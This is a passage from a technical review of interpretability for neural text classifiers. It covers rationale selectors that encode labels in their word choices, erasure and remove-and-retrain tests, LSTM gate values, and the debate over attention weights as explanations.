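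The kept full stop is a faithful explanation of the classifier's output, which depended on nothing else, but it doesn't explain why the selector kept it. If someone replaces "rich" and "lasts" with "dull" and "fades" in the first review, the selector keeps the comma instead and the prediction flips, although none of these words was ever in the rationale. The guarantee that unselected words have no influence applies only to the classifier while the selection stays fixed, not to the two networks together.

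Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue from failures of this kind that faithfulness is too vague a requirement for highlighted words. They trace the failures to a mismatch between what caused the model's decision and the human behaviour that people read into the highlights. Someone who sees "rich" highlighted will assume that the model noticed the word and then judged the beer, when a selector that uses a code has judged the beer before choosing the word. They therefore want the causal chain behind the highlights to match the one that people expect.

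### Codes in trained networks

The evidence from text is mixed on whether such a code arises in practice. Yu, Chang and colleagues trained the model of Lei and colleagues to sort descriptions of a beer's appearance into positive and negative. The selector tended to keep colour words, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", and the classifier was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a network that was given the full descriptions. They suspect that the selector had divided the colours into a positive and a negative group. This is possible, but colour is also part of a beer's appearance, and a reviewer who calls a beer "washed out yellow" probably means it as criticism.

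A second experiment gives clearer evidence. The selector received an extra input, the label that another network had predicted from the full text. With 10% of the words kept, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, almost the 87.6% that a network reached with the whole review. But the share of kept words that matched the human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. This is what one would expect if the classifier got some of its information from the selection itself. In one negative review, the selector kept ". looks", "no" and "no", although the reviewer had called the beer "pretty gross" and compared it to swamp water.

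The most extreme case comes from images. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, an earlier method with a selector and a classifier, to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel out of 784. It was right 96.0% of the time. A separate network, which had learned to recognise digits from random selections of pixels, was right 11.4% of the time when given the same pixels, about as often as a guess among ten digits. The pixels therefore showed almost nothing about the digit. The selector had recognised it and used the pixel's position to pass the answer to the classifier.

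Jethani and colleagues also prove that encoding the label in the choice of features is the best solution under the usual training objective. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature. A penalty on length favors this encoding further, since real evidence is usually longer.

Even when the kept features are real evidence, the selector can leave out one that mattered. Jethani and colleagues created artificial data with eleven random numbers, in which the sign of the eleventh determined which group of the others set the label. A selector can use the eleventh number to pick the right group and then leave that number out, because the classifier can tell from the group which rule to apply. Three methods that train the selector and classifier together kept the eleventh number in only 24% to 62% of cases, although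 it mattered in every case. In a beer review, the word "smell" could similarly show the selector which adjectives to keep and then be left out itself. It would then influence the prediction only through the gates, like the moneybag in the coin game.

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) attributes the poor record of attention weights as explanations partly to a related problem, "combinatorial shortcuts", in which the pattern of weights carries information of its own. The paper reports two methods that reduce the effect.

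A code can also develop when the data contains no trace of it. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, point out that the classifier learns how words relate to labels in the selector's output, not in the full reviews. Early in training, the selector may by chance keep full stops slightly more often in positive reviews. Once the classifier picks up this difference, keeping full stops in positive reviews improves its predictions, so the selector does it more. They found a positive review from which an ordinary selector had kept only a full stop, though they say they picked the example for effect.

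Liu and colleagues' main experiment is less convincing. They trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy, and then trained a classifier on the resulting fragments. This classifier reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while one trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues infer that the first classifier had learned meaningless patterns introduced by the selection. But such patterns should also help it classify new reviews, because the same selector chooses those fragments, and it did much worse on them. It seems more likely that the classifier memorised the training reviews.

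### Closing the channel

A selector that uses a code leaves the real evidence behind, and Yu, Chang and colleagues built their remedy on this. They added a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector dropped. If $L_p$ is the classifier's error and $L_c$ the third network's error, the selector pays a penalty of

$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\; 0)$$

which disappears only when the third network does worse than the classifier by at least $h$. In the punctuation example, both errors are 0, because "rich" and "lasts" are still among the dropped words, so the selector pays $h$. If it keeps "rich" and "lasts" instead, the third network can only guess. Its error rises to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the selector pays nothing as long as $h$ is smaller than that.

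They tested this on short descriptions of a beer's appearance and on sentences in which the network had to name the relation between two marked words. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions from the kept words and from the rest.

| Selector | Beer, kept words | Beer, other words | Relations, kept words | Relations, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
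| Ordinary | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Given the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Given the predicted label, with penalty | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

Without the penalty, the selector that was given the predicted label left more evidence among the words it dropped from the beer reviews than random selection did. The penalty largely corrects this and lowers accuracy only slightly. Still, the dropped words allow 73.6% correct predictions on the beer reviews, so a good deal of evidence remains outside the rationale. The penalty also controls only what the selector leaves out, not what the classifier uses. A selector could keep "rich", "lasts" and the full stop and incur no penalty, even if the classifier uses only the full stop.

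One could instead restrict the selector's input or the words it may keep. If it scored each word without access to the others, it would have to treat all full stops alike and could not encode the label in them. But it also couldn't distinguish a "rich" colour from a "rich" taste. Treviso and Martins used milder restrictions on a selector that explains an existing classifier's predictions to a second, simpler model. They banned stop words from the selection and gradually withheld the classifier's prediction from the selector, until it received the prediction only 20% of the time. The simpler model also ignores word order, so it can't use a code based on position. These measures make a code harder to establish, but the selector can still use colour words, which are not stop words, and a selector that reads the whole text can often infer the hidden prediction.

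Jethani and colleagues instead trained the classifier on random selections, in which each feature has an even chance of being kept. A random selection keeps full stops as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the classifier learns to ignore them and choosing them doesn't help the selector. On handwritten digits, their method, REAL-X, was right 93.8% of the time, and the separate network, given the same pixels, was right 86.7% of the time. The figures were 92.8% and 56.9% for a version that differed mainly in training the selector and classifier together. The comparison favours REAL-X somewhat, because its own classifier learns in the same way as the separate network. Two radiologists ranked four methods on chest X-rays without knowing which was which, and they put REAL-X first almost every time, but their ranking measures plausibility.

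Liu and colleagues look for the code with a second selector, the attacker, which picks words from each review that make the classifier give the wrong answer. For example, if the classifier outputs "positive" whenever it receives a full stop, the attacker can pick the full stop from a negative review. They then also train the classifier to output 0.5 on the attacker's selections, so that these words count as evidence for neither label.

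This doesn't make the classifier indifferent to everything the attacker can find. Suppose the selector keeps some item in every positive review, and the attacker finds the same item in a share $f$ of the negative ones. If there are equally many reviews of each kind, the classifier's error is smallest when its probability of "positive" for that item is

$$q = \frac{1 + f/2}{1 + f}$$

A full stop occurs in every review, so $f = 1$ and $q = 0.75$. A phrase of praise that occurs in one negative review out of ten gives $q = 0.95$. The selector therefore does better with the praise than with the full stop, and the code loses its advantage.

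The attacker succeeded very often before this training and about half the time afterwards, which is close to chance. The early success doesn't prove that the classifiers relied on codes, because many positive reviews contain some honest criticism that an attacker could pick. On beer reviews, the remedy raised the F1 score for agreement with human annotations in all nine comparisons with an ordinary selector, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. On hotel reviews rated for service, the score rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.0%. Accuracy evidently doesn't measure whether the kept words are the right ones, so Liu and colleagues compared them with human annotations, but this again tests plausibility. They trained each text model only once, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

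### Which skipping networks could use a code

A skipping network can develop the same kind of code if its gate reads more than the LSTM that makes the prediction. Leap-LSTM is the clearest case because its gate also reads the text ahead, so it could classify a news item and then keep whichever words stand for the answer. Such a code would explain why the gate worked about as well without reading the current word in one of Huang and colleagues' tests, but the gate may instead have skipped words that the later text made redundant. To test for a code, one could train a separate LSTM on news items with words removed at random, then have it classify items from only the words that Leap-LSTM keeps. If it were much less accurate than Leap-LSTM, the choice of words would convey part of the answer.

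Skim-RNN and the skip gate of Structural-Jump-LSTM base each decision on only one word that the main network may not read in full, and on no later words. This leaves little room for the decisions to encode the answer. Skip RNN and LSTM-Jump base their skips on a state computed only from words they have already read, so the skips can't give the classifier any information about the text that it doesn't already have.

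Hahn and Keller's NEAT has some protection for a different reason. Its LSTMs learned only from random gaps, much like the classifier in REAL-X, so they had no opportunity to learn a code from the attention module's choices. The positions of the module's gaps could still, in principle, carry information about the hidden words.

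## Does removing a word change the prediction as its gate value suggests?

An ordinary LSTM receives every word, whereas a selector withholds most words from its classifier. One can test which words the LSTM's prediction depends on by erasing a word, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. If input gates mark important words, erasing a word with a high gate value should change the prediction more than erasing one with a low value.

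### Erasing words from an LSTM

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words, single entries of word vectors and single hidden units from trained networks. They erased an entry or a unit by setting it to 0, and a word, according to *Beyond Word Importance*, by replacing its whole vector with zeros. A word's importance is the relative increase in the network's error, averaged over the set $E$ of test sentences that contain the word:

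$$I = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{L(e \text{ without the word}) - L(e)}{L(e)}, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{correct label})$$

If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5, $L$ rises from 0.105 to 0.693 and the word scores 5.6. If the probability starts at 0.99 and also falls to 0.5, the word scores 68. The score therefore depends heavily on the probability before the word is erased.

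Li, Monroe and Jurafsky compared three networks that sort film-review sentences into five classes. A simple recurrent network without gates was right 45.3% of the time, an LSTM 50.1% and a bidirectional LSTM 52.6%. Removing "greatest" scored 0.7 in the simple network, 5.6 in the LSTM and 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM. They suggest that gates make LSTMs better at focusing on words that express sentiment, but they did not look at any gate values. "Hated" scored higher in the simple network (4.3) than in the LSTM (3.5). Gates also can't easily explain why "masterpiece" scored 32 in one LSTM and 104 in the other, since both have the same kinds of gates. The more accurate networks probably also gave the correct label a higher probability, which raises the scores by itself.

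Some scores are negative. Erasing "bonehead" from the compliment "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" reduced the bidirectional network's error by 82%. Gate values have no sign, so one should compare them with the size of the change and ignore its direction.

In a recurrent network, the change in the prediction also depends on how the word is erased. Deleting the word removes its step, but replacing it with a vector of zeros keeps the step, and the forget gate still weakens whatever the cell contains. In the earlier example, "dull film overall", deleting "film" changes the score by 0.153, while replacing it with a blank that has a candidate of 0 and the same forget gate of 0.9 changes the score by only 0.081.

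### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A gate picture ranks all the words of a sentence, so a test should cover more than one word at a time. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer, proposed two measures. If $R$ is the set of top-ranked words and $y$ the class that the network predicts for the full text $x$, they are

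$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } R)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid R \text{ alone})$$

If a ranking is good, removing its top words weakens the prediction a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words barely weakens it (low sufficiency).

Suppose a network reads "truly dull second half" and computes the probability of a negative review as $\sigma(s)$. For simplicity, each word adds a fixed amount to $s$: "dull" adds 2, "truly" adds 0.5 and the other two add nothing. The probability for the full phrase is therefore $\sigma(2.5) = 0.924$. The input gates are 0.7 at "half", 0.6 at "dull", 0.4 at "truly" and 0.3 at "second". The table shows the results when $R$ contains the top one or two words of each ranking.

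| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, one word | Comprehensiveness, two words | Sufficiency, one word | Sufficiency, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gate value | 0.000 | 0.302 | 0.424 | 0.043 |
| Random (average) | 0.086 | 0.186 | 0.298 | 0.186 |
| By single-word erasure | 0.302 | 0.424 | 0.043 | 0.000 |

The gate ranking is worse than chance on both measures when only its top word is used, because that word, "half", is useless, but it is better than chance on both when the top two words are used. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words to avoid picking a single cutoff.

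The random ranking is essential because the same score can be good for one network and bad for another. DeYoung and colleagues tested LSTMs that receive their word vectors from BERT, a large pretrained language model. Ranking words by gradient gave a sufficiency score (lower is better) of 0.112 on film reviews and 0.136 on a fact-checking task. Random rankings scored 0.330 and 0.122, so the gradient ranking was much better than chance on the reviews and slightly worse on the fact-checking.

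Another test is whether removing words changes the predicted class, rather than just its probability. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) applies this test to attention weights in LSTMs, GRUs and three other kinds of network. It measures how often removing the word with the highest weight changes the class, and what fraction of the words one must remove to change it.

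### Fragments no one would write

Erasure produces texts unlike those the network was trained on, and networks can behave strangely on them. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one reading-comprehension example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions shrank to 2.3 words. People had an F1 score of 32 when they answered from the shortened questions, compared with 81 for the full ones.

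By the sufficiency measure, "did" would be an excellent explanation of the answer, but the network is unlikely to have based its answer to the full question on that word. More likely, it gives confident answers whatever the question, because it wasn't trained to give less confident answers to fragments.

But a surprising erasure score can also be correct. Another passage says where two football teams practised, and the question asks where the Broncos did. "Broncos" scored as the least important word, and removing it did not change the network's answer, although a person could no longer tell which team was meant. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the network, not the score. A low gate at "Broncos" would be implausible, but it would match what the network does.

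They then trained the networks further to be unsure about shortened inputs. The reading-comprehension network stayed about as accurate on full questions (78.0%, up from 77.4%), but its questions now shrank to 5.0 words instead of 2.3. Two networks can therefore answer full questions about equally well and still give very different erasure results.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject one common form of the objection, that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the odd input caused the output to change. They say that for a given trained network, replacing the words clearly caused the change. Their concern is that if a network never saw a blank in training, its output for one depends largely on its design and random starting weights, while people who read an explanation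 expect it to reflect what the network learned from data.

Their remedy is to train on each text twice, once in full and once with only 5% to 50% of its words left. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. In ordinary BERT networks, replacing words with a vector of zeros sometimes lowered accuracy by ten points more than replacing the same words with a special mask symbol. In tests on sentence pairs after the new training, the choice of replacement made almost no difference.

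The erasure scores often got worse. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best word sets found by random search fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Hase and colleagues conclude that erasure scores are easier to improve when the shortened texts are unfamiliar, and that preferring the ordinary networks as easier to explain would be a mistake. They tested only transformers, but an LSTM can also be trained on incomplete texts. Hahn and Keller had in effect done this with NEAT, so the objection applies much less to their comparison of word selections.

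### Words that hide or reverse each other

Erasing one word at a time can miss important words when a text repeats a point. Suppose two words of praise each add 1.5 to the same cell, and the score is the cell's tanh. The score is 0.995 with both words, 0.905 with only one, and 0 with neither. Erasing either word lowers the score by only 0.09, although erasing both lowers it by 0.995. If the input gates were wide open at both words, the small drop from erasing one would be misleading evidence that the gates overstate its importance.

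Negation causes a different error. In the earlier "not good" illustration, the score is −0.8 with both words, +0.8 without "not" and −1 without "good". With neither word, only the bias of −1 remains. Writing $I_A$ for the score with all words minus the score without the words in $A$,

$$I_{\text{not}} = -1.6, \qquad I_{\text{good}} = 0.2, \qquad I_{\text{not, good}} = 0.2$$

The single-word values add up to −1.4, but the value for the pair is +0.2. No method that gives each word one number and adds them up, including a gate ranking, could reproduce all three values.

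*Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019) reports the same difficulty in translation. Scores from masking one word at a time best identified the single word whose masking would harm the translation most, but a gradient-based score chose better when two or more words were masked. Feng and colleagues found that a word's importance can change abruptly when another word is removed. In a question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" went from most important to least important after they removed the word that had been least important.

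Li, Monroe and Jurafsky tried to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction, which can reveal words that affect it jointly. Checking every set is impossible for hotel reviews of about 120 words, so they trained a second network to choose which words to remove. Its reward for changing the prediction was one divided by the number of words removed, minus a penalty for scattered choices. For a bidirectional LSTM that rated separate aspects of the hotel, the sets were larger than for a network with a different design and sometimes included remarks about the wrong aspect. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky consider the LSTM less interpretable for this reason. But it rated the rooms correctly only 29.8% of the time on a five-point scale, so it may actually have relied on remarks about the wrong aspect.

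### Retraining after removal

Training a new network on the shortened texts avoids unfamiliar inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It ranks the inputs of every example, removes the top share from the data and trains new networks on the rest. It then compares their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. If accuracy falls further than with random removal, the top-ranked inputs contained information that the remaining inputs lack.

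If accuracy doesn't fall further, the result is ambiguous. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a network relies on "great" alone, a faithful ranking puts "great" first and "liked" far down. But after "great" is masked, a new network can learn to use "liked" and do just as well, so ROAR doesn't show that the ranking was right.

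Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the ranking after every round. They mask the top 10% of the words, train a new network, use it to rank the remaining words, and repeat until no words are left. Once "great" is masked, the new network relies on "liked", so a faithful ranking places "liked" among the next words to mask. They tested this recursive version on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same information. When they ranked inputs by the weights of a linear model, the recursive version gave exactly the same result as removing the four informative inputs first, whereas ordinary ROAR did worse.

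To summarise a whole test in one number, they compare two curves. If $b(r)$ is the accuracy after masking a share $r$ of the words at random and $p(r)$ the accuracy after masking by rank, the number is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

A value of 0% is no better than random, and 100% would mean that the first masked words carried all the information. The table gives results for bidirectional LSTMs with attention, averaged over five training runs. Integrated gradients adds up gradients at 50 points between a blank input and the real one.

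| Task | Attention (%) | Gradient (%) | Gradient × input (%) | Integrated gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia, from medical records | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes, from medical records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Premise and hypothesis (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
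| bAbI, one supporting fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention scores at or near the top on every task except the film-review sentences, where integrated gradients scores more than twice as high. Scores also depend on the type of network. On premise and hypothesis pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa, a transformer, but −13.9% with the LSTM. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the first 10% or 20% of the words, so the methods seem better at finding the top few words than at ordering the rest. If gates behave similarly, they might pass a test of the dependence claim but fail a test of the ranking claim.

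Masking can also reveal the correct label. If a method marks "bad" as evidence for a negative label and masks it only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review, and the new network can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. The gradient methods in their test explain the correct label, whereas a network computes its attention weights and gates without that label. The comparison may therefore favour attention somewhat, and would favour gates for the same reason.

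Retraining also changes what the test measures. When Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased entries of word vectors, one entry dominated almost every task they tried. They removed it and retrained, and another entry took over. After they removed both and retrained again, accuracy did not fall, so the tasks didn't require the first entry even though the original network depended on it. ROAR also retrains, so it measures something closer to what the task requires. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it evaluates a type of network rather than one particular trained network.

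This limitation is serious for gates because networks that predict equally well can have very different gate values. A recursive test could show whether LSTMs trained on a task tend to open their gates at useful words, but not whether the gates in a particular coloured sentence are right.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes how to keep the recursive ranking without retraining at every round. The network is trained once, in advance, on partly masked texts, and a separate check confirms that each masked text still resembles its training texts. This makes it possible to test one fixed network, even on a single text.

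ROAR may also favour some rankings for the wrong reason. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and a related test, and advises caution in using them to compare methods. A score that spreads over neighbouring words would be similar to blur in an image, so a test of gates should include a smoothed version of each ranking as a control.

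### Gate values next to gate gradients

No published study seems to correlate the gate values of an LSTM, a GRU or a skipping network with erasure scores word by word. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) came closest in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, using a network that judges whether a premise implies a hypothesis. One layer of LSTMs reads the two sentences, an attention step compares them, and a second layer of LSTMs reads the result. For each word, they plotted the size of the whole gate vector and the size of its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the gates would change the score of the predicted class.

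The equation for a word's contribution $C_t$ shows why the gradient is informative. If the later gates stay fixed, then in each unit $m$

$$\frac{\partial C_t}{\partial i_{t,m}} = w_{y,m}\; o_{T,m} \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_{k,m}\Big)\, \tilde{c}_{t,m}$$

A word's contribution is its input gate value multiplied by the gradient for that gate. In "dull film overall", the gradients are −1.62, 0.09 and 0.20, so "dull" has the largest gradient in magnitude even though it has the lowest gate value.

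Ghaeini and colleagues paired the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses. Within each layer, the gradients of the input, forget and output gates peaked at roughly the same words, and the pattern changed with the hypothesis. For "A kid is taking a nap in the garden", the first-layer gradients were high at "taking" and "in", while the second-layer gradients were concentrated on "nap". For "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family", both the gates and their gradients were high at "with her family".

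Their third hypothesis is the same sentence without "with her family", so comparing the two is in effect an erasure test. The network predicted "neutral" with the phrase and "entailment" without it. Removing a phrase with high gate values therefore changed the prediction, as the usual reading of gates suggests. But this is only one phrase, and Ghaeini and colleagues did not remove one with low gate values for comparison. They judged all three examples by eye.

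### How to test gates

A proper test would take little compute, since erasing each word of a 20-word sentence in turn requires only 20 extra runs of a small network. The network should be trained on texts with random gaps, so that its training data also contains blanks. This could change how its gates develop, so the test should also include a network trained on texts without gaps, to see whether the results are similar.

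One would then rank the words of each sentence by average input gate and compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The comparison needs a random order and an order by rarity, because gates that merely opened at uncommon words might also do well. It also needs gradient × input, which takes little more computation than reading off the gates. Ranking words by the input gate times the later forget gates, and by the complete contribution, would show what the input gate leaves out. Murdoch and Szlam report that scores that ignore later forgetting produce many false positives.

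Even if the gates beat these rankings, they could still be a poor guide to which words matter. Hase and colleagues found that trying many random word sets and keeping the best gave better sufficiency than LIME, the best ranking method they tested, in nine of ten comparisons. Such a search estimates how well any ranking could do on the same network.

A stricter test can also control for rarity by correlating the gate value of a single word, such as "good", with its erasure score across all the sentences that contain it. The word's frequency is constant, so a positive correlation would mean that the gate responds to how much the word matters in its context. Position could still produce a false correlation, because later words have less time to fade, so the test should compare occurrences at similar distances from the end of the sentence.

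Arras and colleagues ran their word-removal test separately on sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly and sentences it had misclassified. A word-removal test of gate values needs both kinds of sentence, because removing the words responsible for a misclassification should improve the prediction.

All these comparisons are correlations. Finding out what a gate does requires changing it while leaving the word in place. In the "not good" illustration, raising the gate at "good" from 0.1 to 0.9 with "not" still in the sentence changes the score from −0.8 to +0.8, so the low gate makes the prediction negative. The same experiment would show whether Li, He and colleagues' translation network failed to incorporate "wrong".

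Forcing a gate in a trained network differs from training a network without it. *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading* (2016) set all the gates of one kind permanently to 1 and trained new networks, whose other weights could adapt. But forced values can be as different from those that occurred in training as blanks are, so it is better to use values that the same gate takes at other words than 0 or 1.

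The last step is to separate the effect of a word's content from its effect through the gates. One runs the network with the word and without it, and records the gates both times. Let $s(a, b)$ be the score when the word's content is present ($a = 1$) or absent ($a = 0$), while the gates take the values recorded with the word ($b = 1$) or without it ($b = 0$). Then

$$\underbrace{s(1,1) - s(0,0)}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{s(1,1) - s(0,1)}_{\text{through content}} + \underbrace{s(0,1) - s(0,0)}_{\text{through gates}}$$

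For "not" in "not good", the whole effect of −1.6 passes through the gate at "good". For "film" in "dull film overall", 0.081 of the effect comes from the word's content and 0.072 from its forget gate. In a real LSTM, this split can depend on whether the content or the gates are switched first, so both orders are worth reporting. The later candidate values also depend on the state and should be switched with the content in both orders.

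Skip gates allow a more direct version of the test because each has only two settings. A researcher can force the network to read a word it skipped, or to skip a word it read, and see whether the prediction changes. In Skip RNN, a single forced update can alter which words the network reads for the rest of the text, so the test should be run twice, first with the later skip decisions held fixed and then with them free to change.

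## What did the dispute over attention weights show about recurrent networks?

Researchers have hardly run such tests on gates, but from 2019 on they ran many of them on attention weights. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with attention reads a text in both directions to get a state $h_t$ for each word, and then computes a weight $\alpha_t$ for each state. The classifier receives the weighted sum $h_\alpha$ in place of the last state:

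$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp\big(v \cdot \tanh(W h_t + b)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(v \cdot \tanh(W h_k + b)\big)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

If the task involves a second text, such as a question about a passage, the score inside the exponential also depends on a summary of that text.

Like a gate, an attention weight lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a signal. But the weights in a text add up to 1, so the network can raise one only by lowering others, whereas an LSTM can open its input gates at every word. Attention also acts later. An input gate scales what the LSTM adds to its state at each word, while an attention weight scales a finished state, which may already contain information from every word in the text. Yet the usual heat map colours word $t$ by the weight of $h_t$.

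### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the attention weight of each word in BiLSTMs with the word's gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and with the change in the prediction after removing the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. They also tested an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so each state depends on only one word. The ranges in the table cover the classes of a task or the three bAbI tasks.

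| Task | BiLSTM, attention and gradient | BiLSTM, attention and erasure | Averaging encoder, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
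| Diabetes, from medical records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia, from medical records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Premise and hypothesis (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Jain and Wallace concede that irrelevant words lower $\tau$, because their ranking is largely arbitrary. But these words should lower $\tau$ for the averaging encoder too. Gradients and erasure also agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, except on SNLI.

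The choice of measure still makes a large difference. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson's correlation, in which the few largest weights count most. For ordinary LSTMs, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB and 0.71 on SST, but only 0.19 on paraphrased questions and 0.16 on the bAbI task with two supporting facts. On film reviews, attention may therefore be highest on the few words with the largest gradients but rank the rest badly. That would give some support to the dependence claim, but not to the ranking claim.

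In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained networks while leaving the states unchanged. For one negative film review, a BiLSTM put a large weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Weights that emphasised "was" instead also gave 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006.

For each text, they also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the divergence came close to this maximum. The clearest exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis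 and moving weight away from them changes the prediction.

### Removing states from the sum

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the states by importance, and left aside how the states relate to words. To remove a state, they set its weight to 0 and scaled up the others so that the weights again added up to 1. Without the rescaling, the weights would have added up to less than 1, which never happened in training.

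In one set of networks, the last attention layer weights whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, which counts in favour of attention. But it seldom changed the predicted class. Removing the top sentence changed the class when removing a random one did not in 12.2% of IMDB reviews, 8.7% of Yahoo Answers questions, and 7.6% and 8.9% of the texts in two other sets of reviews. In 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the class. This is partly because texts often repeat their main point, but most of these networks had ten or fewer sentences to weight.

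Serrano and Smith then removed states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, and ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually needed fewer still. In all 16 networks they tested whose states depended on neighbouring text, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Redundant text delays the change under any ranking, so it can't account for this difference.

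The result depended strongly on how the network produced its states. When a state could contain only the word itself and two neighbours on each side, the class changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder. When each state was only the word's own vector, the class changed after even fewer, and attention ranked the states about as well as the gradient or better. Among the networks that weight words, this last design was 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate, so the mixing that makes attention hard to interpret also improves accuracy.

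### What a fair adversary would have to do

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the adversarial weights as evidence. The network computes its attention weights with a layer trained together with all the others. Jain and Wallace disconnect this layer and choose new weights for each text separately, so they have not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. The search is also very easy, because an IMDB review has 179 words on average, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one probability to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention is meant to give an explanation, which need not be the only possible one.

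Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention, by training BiLSTMs that gave every state the same weight. On the two news tasks, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped these tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then trained eight networks from different random starting weights. The attention weights varied little between networks on SST, but they varied a great deal for patients without diabetes. For those patients, it is less surprising that adversarial weights can differ greatly from the original ones, since ordinary training also produces very different weights.

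In another test, they gave the attention weights of a trained BiLSTM to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table compares F1 scores. The last column uses attention weights from an adversary, a model they trained to imitate the BiLSTM's predictions with different attention weights.

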